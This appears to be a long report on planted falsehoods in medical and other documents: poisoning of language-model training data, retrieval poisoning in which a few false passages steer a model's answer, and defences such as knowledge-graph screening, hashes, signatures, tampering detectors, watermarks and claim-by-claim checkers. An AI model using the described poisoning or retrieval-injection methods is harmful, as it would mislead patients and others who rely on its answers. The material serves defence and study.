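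Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation from Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action, and police had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. After training on the posts, models mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure 183, so a search for that number would have missed more than half of them. In a separate test, passages that gave the correct figure of 24 but used the words "arrests for arson" still led models to repeat the false story in 58% of answers.

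### Screening the answers

Alber and colleagues propose a defence that checks the model's output rather than its training data. It uses a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between named things, such as a drug linked to a disease by the relation "treats". A program finds the medical terms in an answer, identifies the stated relation between them, and looks for that relation in the graph. If it isn't there, the program flags the statement. NYU Langone, the health system where the team works, says the method runs in near real time on ordinary hardware and works with any model.

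In testing, the screen had a recall of 91.9% and an F1 score of 85.7%. Together these imply its precision $P$:

$$P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1} = \frac{0.857 \times 0.919}{2 \times 0.919 - 0.857} \approx 0.80$$

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives 81.3%, which is slightly inconsistent with the other two figures, but either way about one flag in five was wrong.

The screen checks answers against a fixed list of facts, so it doesn't depend on what the model learned from poisoned data. It would probably flag the milk claim, because a medical graph is unlikely to link milk to the treatment of oesophagitis. It could also flag a sound new treatment that nobody has added to the graph yet. Simple links also leave out much of what makes medical advice right or wrong. "Omeprazole treats oesophagitis" is true, but that link doesn't show whether the dose in the answer is safe.

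### What it would cost to check every claim in a corpus

Removing false claims before training would be better, if a developer could afford it. Cheap models make this more realistic than it used to be. In the MExAS experiment of November 2026, it cost 46 cents to have GPT-6-Luna check about 280,000 tokens of short medical texts for errors, or roughly $1.64 per million tokens. At that price, checking the 260 billion tokens that Souly and colleagues used for their largest model would cost about $430,000, and checking two trillion tokens would cost about $3.3 million.

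The false alarms would be a bigger problem than the cost. GPT-6-Luna's precision in that experiment was only 32%, which means it wrongly flagged around 8% of the sound texts. The texts averaged about 120 tokens. If the model had the same error rate on pieces of that size from the 260-billion-token corpus, it would raise around 170 million false alarms. Reviewing them at one minute each would take people almost three million hours. A developer would have to delete the flagged passages unread, and would lose some surprising but true statements, possibly including new discoveries.

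Comparing each claim with retrieved evidence should be more reliable, but it requires much more reading. For a corpus of $T$ tokens with one claim every $c$ tokens, $e$ tokens of evidence per claim and a price of $p$ per token, the cost is

$$C = \frac{T}{c} \times e \times p$$

If a corpus contains one claim every 25 tokens and each check requires 2,000 tokens of evidence, checking all 10.4 billion claims in the smaller corpus costs about $34 million, 80 times as much as reading it once. These values for $c$ and $e$ are assumptions, and halving the evidence would halve the cost.

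A developer could instead check only subjects where falsehoods are dangerous. Alber and colleagues' 60 topics appeared in about 4.5% of the documents in The Pile. If the share were the same here and those documents were of average length, checking them against evidence would cost about $1.5 million. That seems affordable for a large developer, though the evidence would have to come from a collection that nobody had poisoned.

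### How one retrieved passage can decide an answer

A retrieval system doesn't need to train the model on a document. Software cuts each document into passages, turns every passage into a list of numbers that reflects its subject, and stores the lists in an index. It does the same with the user's question $q$ and looks for the passages $d$ with the most similar lists, often using the formula

$$\text{similarity}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

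The software then adds the top few passages to the prompt, and the model bases its answer on them.

The retrieval formula measures how close two texts are in subject, not whether they are true. If a patient asks whether cold milk helps a bleeding gullet, the false sentence matches the question very closely. The collection may contain a million sound documents, but the model receives only the few that rank highest. Even those may not contradict the sentence, since a good guideline on oesophagitis might never mention milk. One false passage can therefore be the only direct answer the model receives, whereas a single false sentence in a training set would probably have almost no effect.

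*Safeguarding large language models*, a survey of attacks and defences, describes an experiment in which Zou and colleagues placed five false texts in a collection for each question they targeted. They got the answer they wanted 90% of the time. The models they used are now old, and they tailored the texts to particular questions, so an ordinary false sentence would presumably succeed less often. But Jeripity Venkata's test showed that newer models still readily follow a false sentence when the prompt contains no warning.

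One defence is to have the model compare the retrieved passages with each other and report any contradictions before it answers. This can reveal a conflict but not which passage is right, and it finds nothing if only one passage covers the subject of the false statement.

Another approach is to isolate the passages. The model answers the question separately from each one, and a program takes the most common answer. A false passage can then affect only its own vote. Suppose that of ten retrieved passages, four answer the question correctly, one answers it falsely and five don't address it. The correct answer wins by four votes to one. With five false passages, as in Zou and colleagues' experiment, and the same four correct ones, it would lose by five to four.

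The vote therefore protects an answer only when several accurate passages support it. The method works better for common medical questions than for questions about a particular patient, where the only evidence may be one line in one note. If the program requires two passages to agree, it will reject that line whether it is true or false. Isolating the passages also takes a separate model call for each one, and it fails on questions that depend on combining them. If one passage gives the dose of an antibiotic and another gives the patient's kidney function, neither alone is enough to show that the dose is wrong.

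## Detecting that a document has been altered

Planting a false sentence in an existing document changes the document, and the change may be easier to detect than the falsehood. A hospital that suspects the line about cold milk could check whether anyone edited the note after the doctor signed it, without deciding whether the advice is good.

Knowing whether a document has been altered doesn't settle whether a line in it is true. Many edits are honest, as when a doctor corrects a wrong dose in a medical note. If a falsehood was there from the first draft, even a perfect method for detecting edits would miss it.

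### Comparing versions and hashes

A reviewer with a trusted copy of the original can use a program to compare the two versions line by line, and then has to judge only the differences. The program needs no medical knowledge and finds deleted lines as easily as added ones, which the language models tested in AbsenceBench could not do.

A reviewer without the full original can still detect a change by using a hash, a short value that a program calculates from a text. Take a note with two lines, "Omeprazole 40 mg" and "No ibuprofen". A toy hash function starts at zero and goes through the text one character at a time, including the line break. At each character, it multiplies the total so far by 31, adds the character's standard code number (52 for "4" and 50 for "2") and keeps the last three digits. Here are the results before and after someone changes 40 to 20:

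| Text | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 421 | 599 |
| Line 1 | 180 | 138 |
| Line 2 | 431 | 431 |

The hash of the whole file shows that something changed but not where. The separate line hashes show that the change is in line 1. Keeping both is best, because someone could delete a line together with its hash, and the whole-file hash would still reveal the change.

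The toy function has only 1,000 possible values, so a forger could quickly find a false note with the same hash as the original. SHA-256, one of the functions in the *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015) from NIST, the US standards institute, has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. NIST considers it computationally infeasible to find two texts with the same hash, and says that any change to a text will very probably change its hash. Even an extra space counts as a change, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence of bad intent.

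A forger who can replace the stored hash as well as the note will escape detection. A digital signature prevents this. The signer's software combines the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the result. If someone changes the dose afterwards, verification fails. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed exactly this text, but not that the text is true. If the false advice about milk was already in the note when the doctor signed it, the signature will still be valid.

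### Edit logs and provenance records

Electronic health record systems usually log which account changed an entry and when, and many keep the earlier wording. If the log shows that someone with no role in the patient's care added the milk line at three in the morning, the hospital has good reason to investigate. But the log identifies an account rather than a person, and an administrator may be able to change it. Printouts and PDFs of the note also don't include the log.

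*Content Credentials* (2026), from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), describes the group's technical standard for a provenance record that travels with a file. Software writes statements about how someone created and edited the file and ties them to its content, and C2PA requires a digital signature on the package. A valid record shows that the statements belong to this file and that nobody has tampered with them. It doesn't show that they are true, and C2PA avoids judging whether provenance data is "good" or "bad". C2PA also encourages developers to let creators decide whether to include certain information, so a record that mentions no edits doesn't prove that there were none. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, a critique from April 2026, argues that people should not yet rely on the standard for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence, because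 it may mislead those who adopt it too early.

### The Tainted Leaks case

In October 2016, the journalist David Satter, a critic of the Russian government, entered his password on a fake Google page, and hackers stole his emails. About two weeks later, a pro-Russian group called CyberBerkut published several of his documents. *Tainted Leaks* (2017), an investigation by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, found extensive changes in one of them and no visible changes in several others.

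That document was Satter's report on an investigative project at Radio Liberty, a broadcaster funded by the US government. His original listed 14 articles, all from Radio Liberty. The forgers expanded the list to 24 in the published version, removed mentions of Radio Liberty, and changed the dates and totals to match. The altered report seemed to describe a campaign that paid for articles throughout the Russian press, including work by the anti-corruption activist Alexei Navalny. Russian state media presented it as evidence of a CIA plot.

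Almost all the added articles were real, so a reader who looked them up would have found them. The forgers' false claim was that Satter's project had supported them. Checking the document for inconsistencies would probably have revealed little either, because the forgers had made the dates and totals consistent. CyberBerkut had posted the pages as screen captures, which lacked the original file's metadata (information about when and how someone created it). Citizen Lab could identify the changes because Satter supplied the original for comparison.

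Such a comparison shows that two versions differ, but the reader still has to trust that the victim's copy is the genuine one. The evidence was stronger in an earlier case, in which CyberBerkut published altered documents from the Open Society Foundations, a grantmaking organisation. Another leak site, DC Leaks, later released unaltered copies of some of the same files, which the magazine Foreign Policy used to spot several changes. Citizen Lab confirmed these, found more, and checked the files against originals from the foundations' IT staff. The forgers would have been much harder to expose if DC Leaks had also released the altered versions and the foundations had lost their originals.

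The forgers also made mistakes that a careful reader could have noticed without seeing the originals. In a budget table, they put a dollar amount in the column for the approval date. In a strategy document, they changed "news site" to "news sites" but left "an" in front of it. These mistakes suggest tampering, though a hurried employee could have made them too.

A signature with a trusted date from before the theft would have helped Satter prove which version was his. It would not have stopped the false version from spreading, since nobody can verify a signature from a screenshot.

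### Traces in scans and photographs

When nobody has the original, the document may contain traces of the edit. In a scan or photograph, a new digit may differ slightly from its neighbours in font, spacing or alignment. The random noise from the camera or scanner may also differ between the edited area and the rest of the image.

Compression can leave a less obvious trace. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block with 64 numbers, and rounds these to multiples of a step size. Suppose a clinic saves a scan with a step of 10, and a forger changes a digit and saves the result with a step of 7. In the untouched parts, the values 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 become 0, 7, 21, 28, 42 and 49, so 14 and 35 never appear. The new digit has been rounded only once, so its blocks can contain 14 or 35. Real files are messier, but detectors look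 for such patterns. Recompressing or resizing the image can hide them, as *ADCD-Net* (2025) points out. Step sizes also differ between devices and programs, and *DocQT* (2026) collects them from real files to test how much this affects detectors.

To train a detector, researchers need many altered images, each with a mask that marks the altered pixels. The detector gives every pixel a score, and training adjusts its parameters to bring the scores closer to the mask. Making convincing forgeries by hand is slow, so a program made the 170,000 in DocTamper, the largest collection. A detector trained on them can learn patterns specific to that program instead of signs of forgery in general. DocTamper has two test sets meant to represent unfamiliar documents, but *Efficient Document Tampering Localization with Multi-Level Discrepancy Features and Unified DCT-Quantization Embedding* (2026) notes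 that these documents look similar to the training ones and that the same process made the forgeries.

### How well the detectors work

In *DocForge-Bench*, Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran 14 published detectors, without retraining them, on eight collections of altered documents. They counted a detector as reliable if its pixel-level F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was at least 0.3 on six of the eight collections, but no detector met that standard.

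The detectors were better at ranking pixels than these scores suggest. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random altered pixel higher than a random unaltered one, and guessing gives 0.5. Many detectors had an AUC above 0.76 on collections where their F1 was close to zero. Zhao and colleagues blame the usual threshold, which counts a pixel as altered if its score is at least 0.5. In a few representative cases, they used ten images of the relevant type to choose a new threshold. This closed 39% to 55% of the gap between the original F1 and the F1 with the best threshold for each image.

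About half the gap therefore remained, and a better threshold can't solve the whole problem. In one collection, 0.27% of the pixels were altered. On an image of a million pixels, a detector that caught 80% of the altered pixels and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would mark about 2,200 correctly and 50,000 incorrectly, giving an F1 of 0.08. The benchmark's pixel scores also exclude genuine documents, so they don't measure how often these detectors would flag a genuine document as forged.

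Qu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained their detector, *TextShield-R1*, from a language model that also accepts images. They started with forged photographs of objects, which are plentiful and easier to detect, and mixed in reading exercises so that the model would keep its ability to read text. Next they used images of altered text with written explanations. For most of the remaining training, they supplied no explanations and rewarded the model for getting the verdict, type of edit, location and altered wording right. When the finished model identifies the altered text, separate text-recognition software finds its exact position.

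The benchmark has about 46,000 fake images and nearly as many real ones, covering documents, identity cards and text in street scenes. The model must classify each image as real, locally altered or wholly generated. The last column below gives the area shared by the model's box and the true one, divided by the total area the two boxes cover.

| Test images | Correct verdict | Overlap with the altered area |
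|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training images | 88.1% | 57.8% |
| From unfamiliar sources | 72.9% | 61.0% |
| Altered by unfamiliar methods | 88.8% | 68.3% |
| In unfamiliar languages | 85.5% | 40.6% |

Verdicts were least accurate on images from unfamiliar sources, which a hospital or bank would often receive. The same base model with ordinary fine-tuning scored 71.1% on these images, so the elaborate training added less than two points there, although it more than doubled the overlap. GPT-4o, an older model with no special training, gave the correct verdict on 51.7% of the familiar kinds of image and almost never located the alteration.

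### Edits made with AI

Image generators can now replace a number in a document and match the surrounding font and background. In *AIForge-Doc*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Ideogram v2 Edit, to change one number in each of 4,061 receipts and forms. Each edit took less than a second and cost about one cent. TruFor, a general image-forgery detector, had an AUC of 0.751 on these documents, compared with 0.96 on an older collection of forged photographs. The DocTamper detector scored 0.563, compared with 0.98 on its own test images. GPT-4o scored 0.509, barely better than guessing.

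None of the three had been trained for such edits, so these results don't show that AI edits are undetectable. One of the paper's authors works for Scam.ai, a forgery-detection company with an interest in the problem. The company has since released another 3,066 forgeries, made with the newer GPT-Image-2.

Some of the edits would be easy to catch by reading them. On one form, "2019/2020" became "2319/2920", which looks perfect but makes no sense. Newer systems consider both how the text looks and whether it makes sense. *SEED* (2026) includes a sample forgery report that flags a meeting time of 5 a.m. because the letters are misaligned and because few business meetings start at that hour.

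Detectors of wholly generated images also seem to do worse on documents than on other photographs. In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) had the same generators remake 545 photographs of documents and 545 of other subjects. The average AUC of six detectors was about seven points lower on the documents. Signs of generation were spread unevenly across a page and were clearer where the text was dense, so a detector that looked only at the centre could miss them.

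### Forged bank statements that look genuine

Editing the text inside a PDF avoids the traces that image detectors look for. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) started with 47 genuine financial documents belonging to one of the researchers. AI agents replaced his name, address and identifying numbers with those of three invented loan applicants, and kept the original fonts and layout. Three people with experience in loan processing or underwriting each reviewed one applicant's files, without knowing that anyone had altered them.

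The reviewers returned 132 judgements and marked 115 files as clear. Only 14 judgements (10.6%) cited a real sign of the edit, in each case a problem with an identifying number, such as an account number that differed between two parts of a statement. They also thought some savings statements looked cropped or had inconsistent backgrounds, but the genuine statements looked the same.

Ren and colleagues deliberately kept the mismatched numbers that their editing process had left. Reviewers cited the mismatch in 9 of 23 cases when it was within a file and in 5 of 78 when it was only between files. They found nothing in the 31 files without a mismatch. Three reviewers are too few for a reliable detection rate, and there is no false-positive rate because the test included no genuine files. The researchers also work for or with Scam.ai. But the pattern is what one would expect if the reviewers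 were catching contradictions and couldn't see the edits themselves.

### Edits to plain text

A changed digit in plain text leaves no visual trace. A reader can look for a change of style, such as a different name for the same drug or an unusually long sentence. This may help when someone has added several paragraphs, but the milk line is only seven words, and a hospital note often mixes several people's styles with template text.

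Detectors of machine-written text often measure how predictable the words are to a language model. *Anchor-ECC* (Deng, Siddeek and colleagues, 2026) cites two methods that examine parts of a text rather than the whole. Lei and colleagues (2025) flag segments that a language model wrote, and Kashtan and Kipnis (2024) look for edits in machine-written text. Short passages are also a problem for these detectors, because if words varied independently, an average over seven of them would be five times as noisy as one over 175. A positive result would only suggest who or what wrote the line. Many doctors now edit AI drafts, so a true line may be machine-written, and a person can write a false one without AI.

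### Watermarks that reveal later edits

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a language model puts into its text by favouring certain words. Most watermarks are meant to survive small edits, so someone could change one claim and the text would still appear to come from the model. Anchor-ECC uses a pattern that breaks where someone edits the text.

The method divides the model's vocabulary into two large groups, labelled 0 and 1, and sets aside 150 common words as boundary markers. The model writes in blocks of seven tokens followed by a marker, so each block has a pattern of seven zeros and ones. One rule for a valid pattern is

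$$\sum_{i=1}^{7} i\,x_i \equiv a \pmod 8$$

where $x_i$ is the label of the token in position $i$ and $a$ is a fixed number. With $a = 6$, the pattern 1110000 is valid because 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. If someone replaces the second word with one from the other group, the pattern becomes 1010000, the sum is 4, and the block fails. Together with a second rule, this leaves only ten valid patterns out of 128. A program with the watermark key can then find the blocks that no longer fit, even if an insertion has shifted all the later words.

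At the strongest setting, Deng and colleagues detected about 99.7% of edited blocks in text from three small models, and wrongly flagged at most 7.6% of unedited ones. However, their simulated edits always replaced a word with one from the other group. A forger who changes 40 to 20 has a roughly even chance of choosing a token from the same group, which would leave the pattern intact. In a smaller test, a language model made realistic edits that distorted a claim, a stance or a source. The method detected 90% of the edited blocks, but its list of possible locations included the exact location only 46% of the time. It flagged harmless grammar corrections just as readily.

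The watermark also makes the writing worse. At the strongest setting, one answer contained the false claim that marathon runners have "smaller body frames due to competitive modesty", which nobody had planted. Weaker settings produce better text but miss many more edits, and the weakest found only 18% to 26% of the edited blocks. The watermark also can't protect a note that a doctor typed, because the model has to add it while generating the text.

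### Whether models notice edits to their own reasoning

A model might detect an edit to its own text without a watermark, if the new words differ from what it would have written. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested this with the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They edited half of these texts, gave them back to the model as its own, and asked whether anyone had changed them. They tested four publicly downloadable models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B.

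Even when warned that someone might have changed the text, the models generally did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Without the warning, they did no better than chance. On two of the three sets of questions, most results were not significantly better than chance even when the researchers had deleted the whole second half of the reasoning. The models detected changes to another model's reasoning about as well as changes to their own, so they don't seem to recognise their own writing in a way that helps.

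When Napa and colleagues told the models the type of edit and asked them to locate it, the models found fewer than 10% of deleted or reworded steps on one set of questions. They located 42.5% to 89.5% of inserted steps, but these were unrelated to the problem. When the researchers inserted a step that was on topic but didn't follow from the rest, accuracy at detecting the change fell well below chance. A planted falsehood is usually on topic too. The strongest commercial models might do better, but the researchers couldn't test them because the models' developers don't let outsiders insert reasoning text.

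## Checking a document claim by claim

When a document shows no trace of an edit, a reviewer can find a planted falsehood only by checking what the document claims. A model that receives the whole discharge note with a general request decides for itself what to test, and may test nothing. The alternative is to give every claim its own check:

1. Split the document into claims.
2. Reword each claim so that a reader can understand it without the rest of the document.
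3. Choose an internal check, a source check, a knowledge check, or more than one.
4. Fetch the evidence that the check needs.
5. Judge the claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved.
6. Confirm that each flagged passage really occurs in the document.
7. Rank the flags by seriousness and certainty, and report them with the evidence.

### The discharge note, step by step

The eleven lines of the note contain more than eleven claims, since the medication list alone gives a drug, a dose and a duration. The milk line becomes two claims, one about medicine and one about what the team advised. Here are five of the claims after rewording, with the verdicts a careful reviewer should reach:

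| Claim | Check | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's haemoglobin was 8.9 g/dL on the day of discharge. | Source | Laboratory record | Supported |
| The team prescribed omeprazole, 40 mg twice daily. | Internal and source | Lines 7 and 8, prescribing record | Supported |
| The team advised the patient to drink cold milk. | Source | Notes by doctors and dietitians | Unresolved, because nobody mentions milk |
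| Cold milk soothes the symptoms of bleeding oesophagitis. | Knowledge | Medical references | Contradicted |
| The team asked the patient to return for an endoscopy in eight weeks. | Source | Doctors' notes, appointments | Unresolved, because nobody has booked it yet |

A program then searches the note for "Drink cold milk" and finds it in line 10. The milk advice goes to the top of the report, because medical knowledge contradicts it and nobody in the chart recommended it. The endoscopy instruction goes to the bottom, because such instructions often first appear in a discharge note.

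### What can go wrong at each step

Splitting a statement into small claims can remove the part that makes it false. "The patient bled because he took ibuprofen" becomes "he bled" and "he took ibuprofen", and both can be true even if the drug had nothing to do with the bleeding. In *MedSNIP*, Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) therefore grouped 5,755 small claims from medical answers into 2,524 "snippets", each of which keeps a judgement with its reasons. For 124 of the snippets, the verdict on the statement in general differed from the verdict for the particular patient. Checking snippets caught false statements at least as well as checking small claims did, and the gain was largest for snippets containing chains of cause and condition.

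Larger units can make a planted falsehood harder to catch. If one snippet covers both the omeprazole and the milk, a model may find good evidence for the omeprazole and accept the whole snippet. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports errors of this kind, in which a model accepted a multipart claim on partial evidence. Iqbal and colleagues' annotators kept an isolated false claim separate from the true ones around it, but they could see doctors' verdicts on every claim, which a program looking for an unknown error would not have.

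Checking a document claim by claim covers only the claims that are extracted. SKEPTHICAL, a paper-reviewing system built by Zubeldia and colleagues, selects one cited claim for every 10,000 characters of a paper, up to ten, and then up to three more that look suspicious. In their test on astrophysics papers, its reviews mentioned 21 planted citation errors, but its citation-checking module had identified only 11 of them. The module missed errors mainly because it had never selected the claims containing them. A falsehood planted in a minor sentence would therefore be more likely to escape the check, and a deleted line leaves no claim to select.

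Splitting a claim into smaller ones can make checking less accurate if each smaller claim doesn't have its own evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 complicated claims from Twitter rumours into 1,169 smaller ones and had people mark the evidence for each. The model Qwen3-14B had an F1 score of 56% on the unsplit claims. With the smaller claims and their correct verdicts in the prompt, it scored 63% if each had its own evidence, but only 59% if the prompt repeated all the evidence after each one. When Qwen had to supply the verdicts itself, as a real system would, the scores were 60% and 43% respectively. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) proposes one remedy, which is to search for evidence on the parts and then score each passage again against the full claim.

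At the verdict step, a system may treat "unsupported" as "false". The tests in *EAVer* (2026) use only the labels "supported" and "unsupported", which would put the milk advice and the repeat endoscopy in the same category. Iqbal and colleagues' search-based checker can instead abstain if five rounds of searching produce no confident answer.

But abstaining can also mean missing false claims. Akhter and colleagues tried a second labeller, which left 35% of the small claims unverified, compared with 16% for Qwen. Its verdicts were worse overall, yet the final scores were about the same, which they attribute to its caution. However, it recognised only 4% of the false claims, compared with 31% for Qwen, so it is less suited to finding a planted falsehood.

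Even a correct "supported" verdict can mislead. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that readers may infer more from a sound claim than the evidence justifies. This could happen with the note that lacks its ibuprofen warning, since every remaining line would pass.

Confirming the passage removes invented findings, such as the "telepathic squirrel" in Parekh and colleagues' test. But models often change a word or two when they quote, so an exact text search also discards good flags. *MedGuards*, a system for clinical notes, instead picks the sentence in the note with the highest similarity to the quotation:

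$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2M}{|x| + |s|}$$

where $M$ is the number of matching characters and $|x|$ and $|s|$ are the lengths of the two sentences. If a model quotes the milk line as "Drink cold milk to soothe symptoms", 34 characters match, the lengths are 38 and 34, and the similarity is 0.94. However, some sentence in the note always has the highest similarity, even when the model has invented its quotation. The program therefore also needs a minimum score.

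### From FActScore to the checkers of 2026

The procedure became standard with FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023. It splits a model's answer into very small claims, checks each one separately against evidence and combines the verdicts. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes several successors. SAFE writes web searches for every claim, and VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. VeriFastScore gives the evidence to a small model trained to extract and judge all the claims in roughly one pass. *EAVer* groups related claims, searches only when the model is unsure, and keeps the evidence for later claims. Most of these systems are meant to catch errors in a model's own answers, so their scores don't show how well they would find a carefully planted falsehood.

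*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a more thorough checker for long research reports. It reads the whole report for context, searches broadly, asks detailed questions about each document it finds, and searches again if it hasn't found enough evidence. Its accuracy was 27.5 percentage points higher than SAFE's. The comparison probably favours it somewhat, because similar checking agents had proposed some of the benchmark's answers, though a person or another agent had to approve each change.

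The same study tested people with doctoral-level expertise on reports in their own fields. Huang and colleagues hid claims with known answers among the rest, four false ones for each true one. The experts judged only 60.8% of these claims correctly, so they must have misjudged at least 24% of the false ones. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which they reviewed the verdicts and evidence of increasingly capable agents. They had more time and better evidence in the later rounds, but the result suggests that a report should show people the evidence for each flag as well as the verdict.

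Judging claims has become cheap. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) reports a cost of $149.82 for 27,751 requests to GPT-5.4, each with one medical claim and its evidence. That is about half a cent per claim, or $1.08 for a document with 200 claims, excluding the cost of splitting the text and finding the evidence. Iqbal and colleagues' snippets reduced the number of these requests by 24% to 73%, but lowered the total cost only when a cheap model did the grouping.

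A model doesn't have to judge every claim itself. *SoK* describes VeriFin, which looks up financial figures in company filings and passes the arithmetic to a solver, a program that works out whether a set of statements can all be true. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other systems accepted between 6 and 92. A system that rejected every claim would get the same result, so the result would be more informative alongside the share of correct claims that VeriFin accepted.

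### Comparing claims with each other

An internal check is harder to divide into small jobs, because any claim might contradict any other. A document with $n$ claims has

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs, so 200 claims make 19,900 pairs. At half a cent each, checking them all would cost about $107, a hundred times as much as checking each claim once.

The two claims in most pairs are unrelated, so a program can first group the claims by topic or by the person, drug or organisation they mention. If the 200 claims fall into 20 groups of ten, each group has 45 pairs and the total drops to 900. The program then misses any contradiction between claims in different groups. For example, an antibiotic dose might be in the group for drugs and the patient's kidney function in the group for laboratory results. Two names for the same drug can also end up in different groups. Putting a claim in several groups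 helps but adds comparisons.

Some errors don't show up in any pair. The wrong total for artificial hip joints, for example, doesn't conflict with any single figure in the financial report, so a program has to recognise the sum and calculate it.

In *CLASH*, Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of filtering on 100 personnel policies from a local government. They wrote 100 clauses that each contradicted an existing one and added them to the policies. The collection had 1,755 clauses, or about 1.5 million pairs. For each clause, their program kept the 25 others that seemed most relevant, which left about 31,000 pairs. GPT-5 mini reduced these to 490, including 92 of the 100 planted contradictions.

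Similar wording is an imperfect guide to contradiction, so the program used two other aids. It added a sentence of context to each clause, because a clause like "The supervisor shall approve all requests" could be about holidays or purchases. On a second collection, of university regulations, this raised the share of contradictions with a correct match among the top 20 results from 74% to 98%. On the local government's policies, the share only rose from 80% to 81%. The program also had a model write an imaginary clause that would contradict the real one, and favoured clauses resembling it. This helped more with the government policies, where the share rose from 81% to 88%.

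GPT-5.1 then judged each of the 490 pairs. Given only the two clauses, it confirmed 81 of the planted contradictions and raised 29 false alarms. Given the five clauses before and after each one as well, it confirmed 76 and raised only five false alarms. The extra text often contained an exception that resolved an apparent conflict. It may also have led the model to dismiss real contradictions, since the model's usual reason for rejecting one was that the two clauses covered different situations.

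The false-alarm counts are too low for a practical estimate because Sami and colleagues left out flags that paired a planted clause with the wrong partner, which made up 184 of the 490 candidates. The models that judged the pairs found 82% to 94% of the contradictions within a policy but only 55% to 59% of those between two policies. The system also found five contradictions that nobody had planted, three in the university's regulations and two in a US federal personnel manual.

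Letting a model search the whole document repeatedly takes less computation. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, a model flags the sentences that seem contradictory, a program removes them, and the model searches the remaining text until it finds nothing more. The model then filters the flagged sentences in a final request. With GPT-4o, one search caught the planted sentence in 54% of the faulty documents. Repeated searching raised this to 63%, but tripled the number of flagged sentences to about six per document. Filtering cut that number to about two, but also lowered the share of documents caught to 57%, which erased most of the gain.

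### Prompts, tools and enforced checks compared

Zubeldia and colleagues compared several checking methods on the same research papers. They took 15 astrophysics preprints from April 2026 and 15 machine-learning preprints from July 2026, all posted after the models' training data ended, and had language models plant 357 errors in them. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics, or general matters such as wording and consistency, and each was subtle, clear or blatant. For example, one subtle citation error changed a result quoted from another paper from 14.3% to 16.5%, and a blatant one turned an upper limit on the energy of cosmic rays into a lower limit. Every paper had a clean copy and three faulty copies, each with one error of every type the paper allowed.

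Twelve systems reviewed the papers. Six were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each run in a single call with either a one-sentence request for a referee report or a structured prompt of 5,946 words. Two more were Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and read files, using Opus 4.7 with the same two prompts. Another, SKEPTHICAL, selects cited claims, retrieves the papers behind them, checks numbers with Python code and tests equations with algebra software. The other three were publicly available reviewing tools. A panel of three models decided whether each review mentioned each planted error, and a researcher who checked 132 of these decisions agreed with 127.

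Each cell below gives the percentage for astrophysics, then for machine learning.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors | Flags judged false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, plain | 4 / 0 | 13 / 4 | 2 / 11 | 27 / 29 | 11.9 / 11.1 | 7.0 / 3.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, structured | 11 / 27 | 58 / 58 | 45 / 62 | 36 / 58 | 37.3 / 51.1 | 5.6 / 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, plain | 9 / 13 | 56 / 56 | 33 / 40 | 49 / 67 | 36.7 / 43.9 | 1.0 / 5.9 |
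| Claude Opus 4.7, structured | 21 / 58 | 79 / 84 | 55 / 78 | 58 / 69 | 53.3 / 72.2 | 5.2 / 11.5 |
| GPT-5.5, plain | 22 / 29 | 80 / 80 | 74 / 78 | 67 / 69 | 60.5 / 63.9 | 8.7 / 9.2 |
| GPT-5.5, structured | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61.3 / 81.1 | 3.4 / 13.0 |
| Claude Code, plain | 9 / 16 | 42 / 42 | 19 / 24 | 44 / 56 | 28.8 / 34.4 | 7.4 / 7.4 |
| Claude Code, structured | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61.0 / 73.3 | 3.5 / 6.8 |
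| SKEPTHICAL | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 70.6 / 76.7 | 2.8 / 4.0 |

Of the public tools, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer found 40.7% of the astrophysics errors, and two small models trained for reviewing found less than 3% of the errors in either field.

The last column gives the share of each reviewer's flags on the clean copies that the judges considered clearly wrong. Zubeldia and colleagues call this the false-positive rate, but it is not the share of sound claims that the reviewer flagged. Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. The judges rejected 30% of them in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of the general flags. SKEPTHICAL's own mathematics module decided which mathematical flags were false, which may have favoured SKEPTHICAL.

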